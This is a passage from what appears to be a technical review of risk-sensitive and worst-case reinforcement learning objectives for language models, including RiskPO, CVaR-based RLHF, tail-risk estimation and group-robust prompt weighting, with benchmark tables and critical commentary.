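The case for RiskPO also rests on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers. Training for the mean often makes entropy collapse, after which the model keeps producing similar answers and rarely finds new solutions. In a simplified model of one update, with step size η,

$$\text{change in entropy} \;\approx\; -\,\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(y\mid x),\,A(x,y)\big)$$

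Entropy falls when the answers with the highest advantages are already the most likely. RiskPO stops reinforcing the best-scoring outcomes and penalises the worst most heavily. If the model gave a wrong answer a high probability, the penalty spreads probability to other answers.

The proof assumes that the model assigns high probability both to its right answers on easy questions and to its wrong answers on hard ones. Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But they compared answers to different questions, while the theorem concerns different answers to the same question, so the support is indirect. Entropy did stay well above its level under GRPO during training.

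The table gives accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is an improved version of GRPO.

| Benchmark | GRPO | DAPO | RiskPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 26.6 | 33.3 |
| AMC | 56.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| MATH500 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 81.8 |
| Minerva | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.5 |
| Olympiad | 39.6 | 40.6 | 41.2 |
| Average | 40.4 | 43.9 | 46.7 |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so RiskPO's lead over DAPO on the two sets amounts to three problems. Those three problems account for 60% of its lead in average score. On easier mathematics, programming and geometry tasks, RiskPO led DAPO by at most one percentage point.

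All these scores are averages. The evidence about the worst outcomes comes from the training questions, where RiskPO and GRPO had almost the same mean reward overall, but RiskPO had a higher mean over the lowest-scoring outcomes.

### Seeking risk among answers

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, also wanted more exploration but made the opposite choice. For each prompt, their objective lies between the mean score of the answers and the maximum:

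$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}\big], \qquad \beta>0$$

Compared with GRPO, it raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct by about 4 percentage points on average, and single-answer accuracy stayed about the same or improved. However, Ren and colleagues found that a risk-seeking version of RiskPO improved only from 52% to 54% on the MATH benchmark after its first 50 steps, while the risk-averse version reached 56%.

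These results are compatible because Jiang and colleagues' method is risk-seeking over the answers to each prompt, while the risk-seeking version of RiskPO is risk-seeking over bundles of questions. With right-or-wrong scores, Jiang and colleagues' objective equals log(1 + p(e^β − 1))/β, where p is the model's success rate on a prompt. This rises steeply when p is small and then flattens. At β = 2, the value they recommend, an extra percentage point of success counts about seven times as much on a prompt the model almost never solves as on one it almost always solves, so training shifts towards hard prompts. The risk-seeking version of RiskPO favours the highest-scoring bundles, which come mostly from easy questions.

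### Worst answers in training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Because RLHF maximises the average score, many very safe answers can make up for a few harmful ones. Risk-averse RLHF, a method from 2024, instead maximises the worst-answer objective, but it needs a separate model for each ε.

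In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes ε as an input, so that an operator can change the level of caution without retraining. They train it at five values of ε from 0.1 to 0.9. A small network turns ε into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, which adds about 1% to the number of parameters. Training uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's form of CVaR, and another network predicts the threshold for each prompt and ε.

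The main tests used a very small model with 70 million parameters and three tasks: avoiding harmful answers, completing film reviews positively, and avoiding toxic language. The table shows CVaR at ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.8, two levels the risk-conditioned model had not trained on. Higher scores are better, and the score at 0.8 is closer to an ordinary average.

| Model | Safety, 0.2 | Safety, 0.8 | Reviews, 0.2 | Reviews, 0.8 | Toxicity, 0.2 | Toxicity, 0.8 |
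|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.460 | −0.400 |
| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Trained at ε = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Separate model for each ε | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 | −0.104 | −0.079 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

The risk-conditioned model nearly matches the separate models everywhere. When Liu and colleagues used another language model as a judge, it chose the separate models' answers in 49% to 56% of comparisons.

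Film reviews were the only task in which more cautious training visibly lowered a score. Training at ε = 0.1 instead of 0.9 lowered the average over the worst 80% of answers from 0.89 to 0.79, but raised the average over the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66. Scores on this task varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In the other two tasks, the model trained at ε = 0.1 did better on both measures. On safety, it also came close to the risk-conditioned model at both levels, so being able to adjust ε added little there.

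Liu and colleagues do not settle how to choose ε for a particular use. They recommend restricting users to a tested range of ε for medical or legal advice, because raising ε can make the model less careful.

### Errors and rare harms in the tail

A small ε also magnifies mistakes in the human feedback, because an error in the estimated reward of a bad run can count up to 1/ε times as much as it would in the mean. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an adversary that reverses some of the comparisons the agent learns its rewards from. In their bound on the total CVaR lost during learning, the part due to reversed labels grows as 1/ε and the part due to sampling noise grows as 1/√ε. Moving from the mean to ε = 0.1 multiplies the reversed-label part by 10 and the sampling-noise part by about 3.2. Their theory and simulations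 cover simple decision problems rather than language models.

Some harmful answers are too rare for any of these methods to sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that rare behaviour will occur when people query a model billions of times a day. An answer with a probability of one in a million would appear about a thousand times in a billion queries, but training on a few answers per prompt would almost never include it. The paper's method estimates such probabilities by altering the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change. It uses the same principle as the cross-entropy sampler, but only to measure the risk, not to train the model to reduce it.

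*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of choosing an ε. The constraint requires the trained model to do no worse than a reference model at any quantile. If training satisfies it exactly, the trained model's CVaR is also no worse than the reference model's at every ε.

### Why prompt selection avoids the worst prompts

In robotics, even the worst environment usually provides something to learn from. A hopper that always falls on a slippery floor still gets further on some runs than on others. A prompt that the model never solves gives every answer the same score of 0. With eight answers per prompt, the chance of getting both right and wrong ones, which GRPO needs for a gradient, is

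| Success rate on the prompt | Chance of a usable group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0% | 0% |

The limitation comes from the reward as well as the objective. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found in controlled experiments that training with right-or-wrong rewards could not produce behaviour the starting model did not sample, but training with sufficiently detailed and accurate rewards could.

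Prompt-selection methods therefore select prompts of intermediate difficulty. The in-context predictor of Wen and colleagues is used to select environments with nearly the worst predicted returns for training robots, but prompts with a predicted success rate near 0.5 for training language models. They tested it with a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows test accuracy in percent. PCL, MoPPS and GRESO are earlier prompt-selection methods.

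| Prompt selection | Standard puzzles | Harder puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 73.8 | 51.1 | 62.5 |
| PCL | 72.8 | 51.0 | 61.9 |
| MoPPS | 73.9 | 52.9 | 63.4 |
| GRESO | 73.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| In-context predictor | 75.1 | 55.7 | 65.4 |

The predictor also reached high accuracy in fewer training steps. But these results don't show robustness in the sense of good performance on the worst fraction of prompts, because the method skips the prompts with the lowest success rates and the scores are averages. Its larger gain on the harder puzzles is encouraging, and prompts that were once too hard can enter training as the model improves. Still, "efficient" describes the result better than "robust". Showing robustness would require measuring accuracy on the worst 10% of prompts, using fresh answers.

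### Worst groups of prompts

Grouping prompts makes it easier to train on the worst cases, because a group with a low average can still contain prompts that the model sometimes solves. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts by recent success rate and gives more weight to groups with a high training loss. In a small test on MATH, accuracy in the worst group was 39.6%, compared with 33.9% under GRPO.

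In their larger experiments, the extra weight initially went to prompts with higher success rates than the typical training prompt, probably because the method ranks groups by GRPO's loss. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) that this loss is similar when all answers are wrong and when all are right. An objective that nominally targets the worst group can therefore favour groups of intermediate difficulty. The method raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by a relative 9% to 13%. A second method, which gave some groups more answers per prompt without changing the average number, raised it by 9% to 11%, so much of the benefit may come from using samples more efficiently.

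Ramesh and colleagues compare whole tasks, such as number puzzles and logic puzzles, by their actual rewards. Strict max-min training put nearly all the weight on whichever task was currently worst. Their method also takes into account how fast each task is improving, and it replaces prompts that give no gradient so that each task keeps its intended share of the batch. Accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than under GRPO and 6 points higher than under DAPO, with similar average accuracy.

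The groups can also be groups of people. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that a single reward model lets majority preferences dominate, and reports smaller gaps between groups when training keeps their rewards separate. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) calculates each answer's advantage within one group's preferences instead of giving minority groups more weight. Neither method maximises a worst-fraction mean. MaxMin-RLHF, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists as an alternative to pooling preferences, maximises the reward of the worst-off group. When there are few groups, CVaR at a small ε often gives the same objective.
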